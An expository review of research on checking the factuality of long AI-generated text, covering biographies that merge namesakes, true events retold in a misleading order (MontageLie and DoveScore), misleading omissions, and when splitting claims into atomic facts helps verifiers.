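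Chiang and Lee then ran the automatic version on all 500 names and added two models. Size made little difference, with Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scoring 86.4 percent and the 13-billion one 86.0 percent. When a model wrote about just one of several people in the passages, that person had the most-viewed Wikipedia page of the group only about half the time, so the models were not simply defaulting to the most famous namesake.

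### Why citations do not settle it

The biographies came with citations, but checking them can miss a merger. The usual measure, citation recall, is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and are supported by the passages they cite. If one sentence about Dick Hanley's birth cites the swimmer's page, and the next, about his death, cites the page of the Hanley known for football, both sentences are supported and citation recall is perfect.

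This argument rests on the definition, and the experiment could not confirm it. Citation recall on AmbigBio was only 55 to 73 percent, depending on the model. Chiang and Lee report that they did not see biographies with high citation recall that were false as a whole, because the models cited too poorly.

Models may cite better now, but evaluations still check their citations one sentence at a time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) evaluates deep research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a long report. Following what it calls standard practice, it uses GPT-5 mini to judge whether each sentence needs a citation and whether its citations support it. The method discards web addresses that the system invented, but a biography that merges two people would pass if each sentence cited a real page that supported it.

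A human reader has an advantage over the metric, since the titles of the cited pages may show that there are two men. But the reader has to open the links and compare the pages with each other, not just with the sentences that cite them.

### Tests beyond biographies and in later models

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) found the same failure in short answers about places, organizations and films as well as people. The researchers built 36,098 questions that each contain an ambiguous name, and supplied documents about the different things the name could refer to. They call an answer "merged" if it gives several of the possible answers without saying which person or thing each one applies to, and they consider this the most problematic kind. Asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate, the smallest Llama 2 model replied that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from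 1829 to 1838. The documents support both terms, but Joseph R. Grundy served the first and Felix Grundy the second.

GPT-4 gave a complete answer, with every name properly distinguished, to about 38 percent of the questions. Lee and colleagues raised this to 58 percent by adding two worked examples to the prompt, with answers that covered everyone who shared the name. Chiang and Lee had also put ambiguous names into their examples, but their sample answers covered only one of the namesakes, and the examples brought no clear benefit. Examples probably need to show the people being told apart, not just include an ambiguous name.

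Separating the documents helps too. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each document to a separate copy of a model, had the copies debate, and then combined their answers in another step. With GPT-4o mini, this beat a single prompt containing all the documents by 11.5 points on AmbigDocs. A copy given only a document about Michael Jordan the professor cannot give him the basketball player's birthday, although the combining step still could. Answers score well for including every valid possibility, so the score doesn't measure how often people were merged.

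*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) found such mergers in a test of three systems that answer questions from American company filings. Amin put 20 questions to each system three times and told the models to cite the filings they used. Six of the 180 attempts produced confident falsehoods, all of which conflated people who shared a surname. All six came from a system in which the model writes a database query and answers from the rows it gets back. A second system, which first identified the person by the number that the securities regulator assigns to each filer, made no such errors. The third, an ordinary search for similar passages, also made none, but it reliably answered only 3 of the 20 questions. Amin deliberately chose people with shared surnames, so the rate of six in 180 doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

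The same caution applies to AmbigBio. Its names were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates above describe what happens when the sources are confusing. Most requests for a biography probably concern someone whom the search results identify clearly.

Such cases occur in ordinary use, and an average score would not convey their consequences. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading a Google AI summary that falsely said he had been convicted of sexual offenses. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that the material came from articles about another man with the same last name, and that Google had apologized. MacIsaac later sued, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). AmbigBio's collection of shared article titles might not include a pair like this, where only the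 surname matches. News articles often drop the first name after the opening paragraph, so a later passage could seem to support a claim about the wrong MacIsaac.

### When the source is not divided by person

D-FActScore needs a page for each person, which Wikipedia supplies but the open web doesn't. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with no Wikipedia article. A checker might find a LinkedIn profile and several lists of publications under the student's name, and would have to work out which belong together before verifying anything. If it grouped them wrongly, the evidence would merge different people just as the biography does.

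Models can do this sorting when given good evidence. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five AI systems whether two mentions in sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five of the pairs were different people with identical names, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the systems got all 25 decisions on these pairs wrong. Given a sourced description of each person's period, family and political setting, they got 24 right and declined to answer one. Names could still mislead a weaker model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly separated ten pairs when it saw only the descriptions, but wrongly merged them when the names were restored.

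Fixing the identity before searching is easier still. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, had agents compile the careers of 398 politicians from the web. To exclude namesakes, each search started from a full name, nationality and known offices, plus a birth year where useful. About 90 percent of the claims were correct under a check designed to catch facts about the wrong person. The errors also include wrong dates and institutions, so mergers account for at most part of them. This approach requires identifying details in advance, which a user who types only a name has not provided.

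A fact-checker could also build the divided source automatically. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a collection of 38 million statements that a language model generated about 1.6 million entities. Each entity has its own identifier and a short description, so facts about Munich the city stay separate from facts about *Munich* the 2005 film. For each new name, the model receives the statement the name came from, along with the names and descriptions of the most similar existing entries. It then picks one of those entries, creates a new one or abstains. A fact-checker could use this procedure, but the model-generated statements would need checking before they could serve as evidence.

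Chiang and Lee acknowledge that D-FActScore misses one kind of false combination even when the source is perfectly divided. Their example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true and nobody could confuse the city with the mountain, but the causal link between the facts is false, and D-FActScore does not check that link.

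## True events retold in a false order

Readers tend to assume that the earlier events in a story help explain the later ones. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. In a false version, Amy goes to the movies with John first, then Mike hits her and they break up. The outing now seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts blame onto Amy.

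Both versions contain the same three true facts, so a checker that looks up each fact separately has to give both versions the same score. The error resembles the wrong discourse links found in summaries, but it occurs on a larger scale, and the false link need not appear in any word or sentence.

Zheng and colleagues call such texts montage-style lies, after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to create a new meaning. Their test set, MontageLie (May 2025), measures whether automatic checkers can distinguish these texts from honest summaries.

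### Building the false versions

MontageLie has 1,303 items, each based on a long source and an accurate summary of it. Of these items, 666 come from SummScreen, a collection of television transcripts with recaps, and 637 come from BookSum, a collection of literary texts with summaries. The sources average about 4,200 words, and the texts to be checked average about 260.

GPT-4o mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list by a set amount. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time. At each step it received the text so far and the next event, with the instruction that this event happened after everything already told. When it received the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the false order. The instructions also discouraged unnecessary linking phrases, so the false sequence often depends only on the order of the sentences.

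Each text, true or false, also has a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but tells the story differently, for instance with a flashback. A flashback can present events out of order without misleading anyone, so a checker has to work out when the events happened according to each text, rather than just compare the order of the sentences.

The shuffle degree measures how far the false order departs from the true one. It is the number of inversions, which are pairs of events in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs:

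$$D = \frac{\text{inversions}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A story with five events has ten pairs of events. Swapping two neighboring events reverses one pair, so the shuffle degree is 1/10. Telling the story backwards reverses all ten pairs, so the shuffle degree is 1. In the story about Amy, moving the outing from last place to first reverses two of the three pairs, so the shuffle degree is 2/3.

| Level | Shuffle degree | Reversed pairs in a story of 10 events (of 45) |
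|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 36–40 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 25–29 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 3–6 |

A nearly reversed story counts as easy because so much of it conflicts with the source. In a five-event story, the extreme level, which is the hardest, always means that two neighboring events are swapped. In a 20-event story, it means that 10 to 28 of the 190 pairs of events are reversed, so even the hardest texts can be quite disordered.

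Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 of the false texts. They judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96 percent of the texts at every level, and that the events themselves were intact in at least 98 percent. But a change in the order of events is already a change in meaning, so these figures don't measure how often a reader would draw a false conclusion about cause or blame.

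### Why the smallest units did worst

The table gives each checker's AUC-ROC as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50. The last row is DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed for this problem.

| Checker | Unit it checks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | Atomic fact | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentence | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
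| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | Atomic fact, plus order | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore performed no better than guessing, while the same model reading the whole text scored almost 14 points higher. An atomic fact contains only one event, so it can't show the order of events. When a story is split into such facts, the true and false versions produce nearly the same list, without the order that distinguishes them. A sentence can hold two events and the relation between them, as in "Mike hit Amy after she went out with John", so a sentence checker has some chance of detecting a reversal.

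Zheng and colleagues suggest that SummaC and AlignScore beat FActScore because of these larger units, but the scores by level make this doubtful. A checker that detects the order of events should score lower when fewer events are out of place, and GPT-4o mini's score did fall by 10 points between the easy and extreme levels. AlignScore's score hardly changed, and ROUGE, which only counts shared words, averaged about 54 and varied just as little. SummaC and AlignScore may therefore owe most of their small advantage to differences in wording between the honest and false texts.

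Reading the whole text was not enough either. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave high scores to both honest and false texts and performed close to chance. Even GPT-4o mini, which had the best whole-text result, would rank a false text above an honest one, or tie them, in more than a third of comparisons.

The checkers gave similar scores to texts and their paraphrases. Zheng and colleagues count this as a strength, since an accurate flashback should not lower a score. But FActScore's scores are similar because it does not check order, which is also why it misses the false stories.

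### How DoveScore adds order

DoveScore still checks atomic facts, but it also checks their order. A decomposer splits the text into a list of event facts, such as "Mike hit Amy", which belong at some point in a sequence, and a list of descriptive facts, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", which do not depend on order. A fact checker then compares every fact with the source. The event score *S<sub>E</sub>* is the share of event facts that the source supports, and the descriptive score *S<sub>D</sub>* is the same share for descriptive facts.

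The third component, the sorter, takes the supported event facts and arranges them twice, once in the order that the source gives and once in the order that the checked text gives. The event order score *S<sub>EO</sub>* is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two arrangements. The final score weights events and descriptions by how many of each the text contains:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

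Here α is the share of facts that are event facts. If the false story about Amy includes the description of her, it has three event facts and one descriptive fact, so α is 3/4. All four facts are correct, but only one of the three pairs of events is in the right order. The score is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4, or 0.5, while FActScore would give 1.0.

Smaller reorderings have much less effect. Suppose that a text has five event facts and five descriptive facts, all correct, and that two neighboring events have changed places. Then *S<sub>E</sub>* and *S<sub>D</sub>* are both 1, *S<sub>EO</sub>* is 0.9 and α is 0.5:

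$$0.5 \times 1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.95$$

This score is only slightly below FActScore's 1.0, and ordinary mistakes by the components can easily hide the difference. If the fact checker wrongly rejects one of the ten facts in an accurate text, that text scores 0.90 and ranks below the one with the false order. If the sorter swaps two neighboring events in an accurate text, the two texts tie at 0.95.

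The results at the extreme level fit this arithmetic. DoveScore scored 57.87 there, behind Qwen3-32B at 59.24 and GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at 58.57. It led at the other three levels, but its average was only about one point above that of the whole-text judge using the same model. Its gain over FActScore was much larger, at almost 15 points. For someone who already has a capable model reading the whole text, DoveScore's main attraction is that it can identify which events are out of order.

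DoveScore also penalizes every reversed pair equally. Many television episodes follow separate plots, and swapping scenes from different plots may not matter, but it lowers the score as much as a swap that makes a victim's later outing look like the cause of an attack. Simultaneous events cause a related problem, because the sorter must put them in some order, and that order may differ between the two texts.

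Zheng and colleagues suggest using DoveScore to check medical reports, legal testimony and news about protests, where the order of events can determine who is responsible. An AUC-ROC of 65 is too low for a filter in such settings. The evidence also comes from English texts, and one model wrote all the false versions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from misinformation written by people.

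### Later models and the order of events

The models in those tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models still have trouble with order, according to *LongNovel* (2026), which tests how well models detect errors in summaries of Chinese and English fiction. Each model receives a summary and its source, which is about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. In an order error, the summary reverses or scrambles the order of two or more events. In a causal error, it invents a cause, swaps cause and effect, or gives the wrong reason for something that did happen.

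These two types tended to be the hardest to detect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.8 percent of wrong numbers but only 36.3 percent of errors of order. A model gets credit only if its explanation identifies the right fault, and a summary may contain several, so GPT-5.2-chat may have rejected some misordered summaries for other reasons. But the same rule applies to wrong numbers, and the gap is very wide. The two human annotators also agreed least on errors of order, although their agreement was still high (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

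DoveScore's sorter depends on the narrower skill of recovering a timeline from a story. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* with 360 passages they wrote themselves, most without dates. Five models had to choose the relation between every pair of events from 13 options, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". The best, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right on 75 percent of the pairs for which it gave a usable answer. Always choosing "before" would have been right on 59 percent of the same pairs.

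DeepSeek's accuracy was above 90 percent when the story, the list of events supplied with it, or both followed the true order, but 74 percent when both put the later event first. GPT-6-Luna, the second-best model, scored 71 percent in that case. These were inexpensive models (the full set of runs cost about $9), so stronger ones may do better.

An accurate answer that uses a flashback could create this situation for DoveScore if the decomposer lists facts in the order the text tells them. If the sorter then treated that order as chronological, it would report a false sequence in that answer. Overlapping events were even harder, because Sakhawat and colleagues found that every model almost always failed to recognize partial overlap, and a sorted list cannot represent it.

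Errors of this kind also occur when nobody plants them. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that turns mental health records into patient histories. In 52 of its summaries, an automatic judge found 5 distorted claims but 257 events placed at the wrong time, about 4 percent of all events. At least half of the summaries had no misplaced events. If only the claims had been checked, nearly all of this material would have passed.

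Models can both write such texts and be misled by them. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models often accepted unsupported conclusions when given true fragments, for example by assuming that events happened in the order they were told.

### Checking the relation as a claim

Sorting events can check their sequence but doesn't establish cause. Several systems instead try to extract the relation between two events and verify it like any other claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* instructs the splitter to list the relations in a sentence, including causes, conditions and time sequence, and then to split the sentence using both the original text and the list. Because the splitter handles one sentence at a time, it can still miss a relation that arises only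 from two neighboring sentences.

TriQua, the system by Liu and colleagues, attaches such information to the fact it belongs to. For example, the main fact could be that the Norrby Observatory closed, with "because it could not buy fuel" attached as a qualifier. The verifier can accept the closure but reject the stated cause, and the score counts the two separately. Liu and colleagues did not test TriQua on reordered stories. It would probably help most where the text uses a word such as "because" or "after".

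Causal claims also differ in strength. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) distinguishes between events that cause another event, events that prevent it, and events merely intended to cause it. If a source mentions only that a company ran a marketing campaign to raise sales, a text that credits the campaign with higher sales goes beyond the source, because sales may never have risen. The paper's method looks for these relations within the claim, within the evidence and between the two, then applies rules to reach the most probable verdict.

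For longer answers, *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* builds a graph that connects facts from distant parts of the text if they share a person, place or qualifier. The system reasons along several connections at once, so it can examine together facts that a sentence-by-sentence splitter would keep separate. Another option is to keep the original text and judge each sentence alongside the ones before it.

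Even a perfect check of order and stated causes would pass the misleading observatory answer given at the start, which mentions a fire in 1940, a closure in 1943 and a reopening in 1952. The events are in the right order and the answer doesn't state that one caused another, so DoveScore would give it 1.0. The answer is misleading because it leaves out that volunteers repaired the dome within weeks and that the town later ran short of fuel.

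### When true facts are missing

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often an incomplete set of true facts gives the wrong impression. In the experiment, groups of AI agents discussed 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 split the background of each case into atomic facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interpreted or judged the case. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, and the group discussed the case for three rounds.

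By the time the agents had finished summarizing and answering one another, about 22 to 72 percent of the critical facts were missing from every agent's answer, depending on the model and on which agents could communicate with each other. Discussion seems to have caused much of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 68 percent of the critical facts when all the agents could talk to each other, but 19 percent over three rounds without interaction. The facts that survived were also more general than those that were lost.

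GPT-5 then judged whether someone relying on the surviving facts would get a misleading picture of the original case. The table gives the percentage of cases where it found they would.

| Surviving facts | Cases | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by at least one agent | Moral dilemmas | 31.0 | 52.8 | 64.5 |
| Kept by at least one agent | News | 33.9 | 49.3 | 58.4 |
| Kept by every agent | Moral dilemmas | 96.6 | 96.5 | 97.2 |
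| Kept by every agent | News | 90.3 | 89.5 | 89.8 |

Every surviving fact comes from the original background, so a checker that compared each one with that background should pass them all. The first two rows are more informative because the rate rises as facts disappear. The figures for facts kept by every agent were already around 90 percent or higher after one round. By then, the agents may have shared too few facts to reconstruct anything, which is a different problem from a plausible but false picture.

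The exact rates depend heavily on GPT-5, which chose the facts, marked the critical ones and judged the result. The published rates also begin after the first round, so they don't show how often GPT-5 would call an account misleading if it included all the facts.

Wan and colleagues ran a separate test with a clearer standard of correctness. They used moral dilemmas on which people largely agreed and which a single model judged correctly when given the full story. After a group discussion, the final judgment was wrong in 19.2 percent of these cases. Lost facts may have contributed, but agents also tended to drift toward the model's usual opinions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of omission.

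To find an omission, a checker must start with the source and ask what the text should have included. The usual method starts with the claims in the text and looks for support, so it can miss omissions. In *CliniCIRCA*, the summaries contained only about half of the medical concepts in the records, but the claim-level judge could not detect this because it scored only the claims in the summaries.

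One remedy is to measure coverage. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues verify the atomic claims in a long answer and check which expected aspects of the topic those claims address. This would reveal that an answer about the observatory never explains why it closed. But most omissions are harmless, and a short summary has to leave out nearly everything. An answer can also score high on coverage while omitting a crucial qualification.

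Models that judge directly whether an omission misleads are not yet reliable. *What's Left Unsaid?* used news previews to test models that read both images and text. Standard models missed many misleading omissions. Models that reason step by step found more, but often treated minor, harmless discrepancies as misleading. In *RCMN* (2026), models saw a public message and some context but not the full evidence. They could often work out how readers would interpret the message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when the answer depended on missing information.

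People also disagree about which facts are critical. When three annotators reviewed this in Wan and colleagues' data, their average match rate was 77 percent and their agreement with one another was only 0.54, compared with 0.95 for identifying which side an agent had taken. A detector of misleading omissions therefore has to be trained and scored on labels that are open to dispute.

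## When splitting a claim helps the checker and when it hurts

Checking atomic facts one by one misses errors such as biographies that merge different people and stories that put events in the wrong order. It should work better on the errors it was designed to catch, where one statement inside a longer claim is wrong, but even there experiments have produced mixed results on whether splitting helps.

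*CREDENCE* gives a pair of scientific claims that shows why splitting should help. Both say that a gene variant, APOE4, increases the production of one protein in neurons and the phosphorylation of another. The first claim adds that these changes delay the degeneration of certain neurons, while the second says they cause it. The evidence supports the first claim and refutes the second, but a verifier that read each claim whole accepted both. Two of the three statements in the false claim were right, and they outweighed the third. After splitting, the verifier rejected the third statement. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports a similar pattern among its remaining errors, where the verifier tended to accept an unsplit claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them.

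The drawback is that every extra claim needs its own evidence and its own verdict, and either can be wrong.

### Matched evidence and correct labels

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested evidence and verdicts separately. They selected 399 rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, each long enough to contain several facts. GPT-3.5 split these into 1,169 sub-claims, about three per rumor. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event. Three doctoral students labeled the sub-claims true, false or unverified, and marked the shortest set of sentences that justified each label. Their chance-corrected agreement on 300 shared sub-claims was 0.81.

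Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model from 2025, then judged whether each whole claim was true or false. Akhter and colleagues left out claims whose truth was never settled, leaving 274. In one setup, the prompt repeated all the claim's evidence after every sub-claim. In the other, each sub-claim came only with the sentences the annotators had marked for it. The prompt gave the annotators' labels for the sub-claims, labels predicted by a program, or no labels. The table gives the macro F1 for the final verdict. With the unsplit claim and all its evidence, the model scored 0.564.

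| Evidence for each sub-claim | Correct labels | No labels | Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | Labels predicted by a graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the claim's evidence, repeated | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.434 | 0.442 |
| Only the matching sentences | 0.627 | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.584 |

When the evidence sentences matched each sub-claim and the labels were correct, the model corrected about two of its earlier mistakes for every new one it made. When the same evidence was repeated across sub-claims, the gain from correct labels was small enough to be due to chance. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence matches each sub-claim and the labels are reliable.

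The labels seem to matter more than the paper's title suggests. Without them, matched evidence scored 0.549, slightly below the unsplit claim, though its balanced accuracy was slightly higher (62.2 percent against 60.7). The best result therefore depends on giving the model the correct verdict on every part of the claim, which a working fact-checker would have to determine itself. Even with the labels, the score only reached 0.627. One reason may be that about a third of the sub-claims were unverified, which is little help to a model that must answer true or false.

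The predicted labels are closer to real use. They still scored 0.596 with matched evidence, but the score fell to 0.434 with repeated evidence. These results come from a test set of only 78 claims, 55 of them labeled true or false, and the graph network's score with matched evidence varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12). Even here, people had chosen the matching sentences. Pipelines such as FActScore approximate matched evidence by searching separately for each fact, but the search will sometimes return the wrong passage.

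Akhter and colleagues also argue that a labeler should abstain when unsure. The graph network labeled 35 percent of the sub-claims unverified, compared with 16 percent for Qwen3-14B, and its macro F1 on the sub-claims was 11 points lower. Yet the final verdicts based on the two models' labels were almost equally good. This suggests that a cautious labeler harms the final verdict less than its sub-claim score implies. It does not show that caution is better, since Qwen3-14B did slightly better with matched evidence. The graph network also identified only 4 percent of the false sub-claims, so it would be nearly useless for locating errors.

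Two other datasets had neither labels nor matched evidence for the sub-claims, so Akhter and colleagues could test only the repeated-evidence setup. On 163 claims about COVID-19, splitting lowered macro F1 from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.688, a drop too large and consistent to be due to chance.

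### Strong verifiers, weak verifiers and long texts

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, varied the splitting method, the verifier and the length of the text. They ran the splitting prompts of three existing systems, VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore, all with GPT-4o mini. FActScore's prompt is designed to produce the smallest possible facts, while VeriScore's is designed to keep only claims that can be verified. The size of an "atomic" fact depends on the prompt. From the same ChatGPT answers, which averaged 67 tokens, VeriScore's prompt produced 5.1 sub-claims per answer, WiCE's 5.4 and FActScore's 8.7.

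The table gives the balanced accuracy of the final verdict, as a percentage. AlignScore and MiniCheck are smaller models trained for fact-checking.

| Text | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
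| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting claims into small facts with FActScore improved AlignScore's result, which was close to chance on the unsplit claims, but lowered the much stronger MiniCheck's result by almost 9 points on the same claims. On the ChatGPT answers, it lowered the result of GPT-4o mini, the stronger verifier there, by more than 7 points. VeriScore's prompt instead lowered AlignScore's result and raised GPT-4o mini's, so whether splitting helps doesn't depend only on the verifier's strength.

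Hu and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off. A verifier is more accurate on simple claims, but splitting adds mistakes of its own. They write the accuracy with and without splitting as

$$A_{\text{whole}} = A(k_o)\,(1-e_r) \qquad A_{\text{split}} = A(k_d)\,(1-E_d)\,(1-E_r)$$

Here *A*(*k*) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. The original text's complexity (*k<sub>o</sub>*) is higher than the average sub-claim's (*k<sub>d</sub>*). The error rate of one search for evidence is *e<sub>r</sub>*, the accumulated error of all the searches is *E<sub>r</sub>*, and the error from splitting itself is *E<sub>d</sub>*.

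As a hypothetical example, suppose that one search reduces accuracy by 5 percent, and that splitting and all its searches together reduce it by 20 percent. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on small claims gains from splitting, since 0.80 × 0.80 is 0.64 and 0.60 × 0.95 is 0.57. A strong verifier that goes from 0.85 to 0.90 does worse with splitting, at 0.72 compared with 0.81. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms, so a designer can use their formula to explain a result afterward but not to predict whether splitting will help a particular system.

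The formula implies that longer texts should benefit more from splitting. To test this, they combined sentences from Bing Chat answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and fell to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it was 0.62 without splitting, rose to 0.73 with six claims and fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences, a much coarser split than FActScore's several facts per sentence.

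A second test of length is less convincing. Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that preceded them. Without splitting, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy dropped from 80.0 to 55.5 percent. Splitting now helped slightly, with a best result of 56.5 percent. But each lengthened text kept its original claim's label, even though any of the added sentences could be unsupported. Some labels are probably wrong, which would pull every method's accuracy toward 50 percent.

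Hu and colleagues read cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after it was split. FActScore's prompt tended to produce claims that were too finely split, repetitive or vague. For example, an answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, ends with the statement that the jet's success will depend on several factors. FActScore's prompt turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what the factor affects and which aircraft "its" refers to. VeriScore's prompt dropped the whole sentence.

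Some of this damage can be repaired. When a model listed the errors in a split and revised it, balanced accuracy with FActScore's prompt and GPT-4o mini rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent on the ChatGPT answers. The unsplit answers had scored 65.3 percent, so even after revision, splitting improved accuracy by less than two points.

### How small errors add up

The rule for combining verdicts can undo the benefit of accurate ones. Under the strict rule, where one rejection fails the whole answer, a verifier that wrongly and independently rejects each true claim with probability *p* will fail an answer with *n* true claims with probability

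$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, it fails 40 percent of fully true answers with 10 claims and 79 percent of those with 30. To fail only 5 percent of fully true answers with 30 claims, it could wrongly reject only about 0.17 percent of true claims. Mistakes often occur in groups, for example when several claims share the same unclear pronoun, so the actual failure rates are lower than these figures. Even so, splitting an answer more finely produces more false alarms unless the verifier becomes more accurate on the smaller claims.

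The same mistakes can make a detector look better at finding errors. If the verifier overlooks 20 percent of false claims, the detector flags an answer with one false claim 87 percent of the time when the answer has 10 claims and 95 percent of the time when it has 30. The rate rises because the verifier has more true claims to reject by mistake, not because it is better at spotting the false one. A detector can therefore have high recall for whole answers and still be poor at locating the errors in them.

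Softer rules have the opposite problem. Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.34 and the text fails. If 29 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.59 and the text passes, even though the lowest score is the same. A designer who changes the size of the claims also changes how strict the detector is, unless they adjust the threshold too.

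### Whether each verifier has a best size

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of information in a claim without changing its subject matter. They took atomic facts that people had labeled in biographies written by ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity, merged them in pairs, and kept merging the results until they had claims with 16 facts. They also split single facts into fragments with almost no information, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*. They measured a claim's size by its atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a single fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with 16 facts has atomicity 4.

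They measured the verifier's confidence at each size as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". When the verifiers received retrieved passages as evidence, confidence peaked at one fact for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two facts for an older Llama model and four for a T5 model trained on this task. Changing the prompt could also move a model's peak. So the best size depends on the verifier, at least by this measure, and a splitter tuned for one verifier may not suit another.

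Confidence is only a stand-in for accuracy, though the two were closely correlated (0.88) across tests by Lu and colleagues. They used the verifier's confidence to train a small program that decides, after each split, whether to split again. For claims with two or four facts, the program raised confidence by 0.07 on average compared with fixed splitting methods. It also raised accuracy by 0.12, but only on the claims from Perplexity. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, the verifier became more confident but less accurate. With retrieved passages, its accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 under the four fixed methods.

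Lu and colleagues attribute this to the ChatGPT claims being too hard for the verifier. Another possible explanation is their aggregation rule, which accepts a claim only if every piece passes. Six of the twelve results for fixed methods on the four-fact ChatGPT claims are exactly 0.835, and five of the twelve on the Perplexity claims are exactly 0.392. These scores would arise if those methods rejected every claim, and if 83.5 percent of the ChatGPT claims but only 39.2 percent of the Perplexity claims contained an error. In that case, any method that accepts more claims would tend to lose accuracy on the ChatGPT claims and gain it on the Perplexity claims, however well it distinguishes correct claims from incorrect ones. The reported gain of 0.12 may partly reflect this.

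This kind of test also can't measure the losses described in earlier sections. Its larger claims combine facts that people labeled separately, so a verifier gets no credit for detecting that several true facts together give a false impression.

### Small gains and large ones

Tests with more recent models mostly find that splitting makes little difference. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to split the claims in 12 datasets and compared ten detectors with and without splitting. A split claim passed only if all its facts did. Nine detectors gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points of macro F1. The two weakest, AlignScore and GPT-4o, gained the most, which fits the idea that splitting mainly helps weak verifiers. The tenth, GPT-5.2, was the strongest general model in the test and fell from 86.1 to 85.9. FaithLens itself, an 8-billion-parameter detector, rose from 86.4 to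 86.6, and Si and colleagues conclude that it doesn't need splitting.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, had reached a similar result earlier. Splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialized fact-checkers. Claims typically contained two to four facts, so checking each fact separately took two to four times as much computation. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

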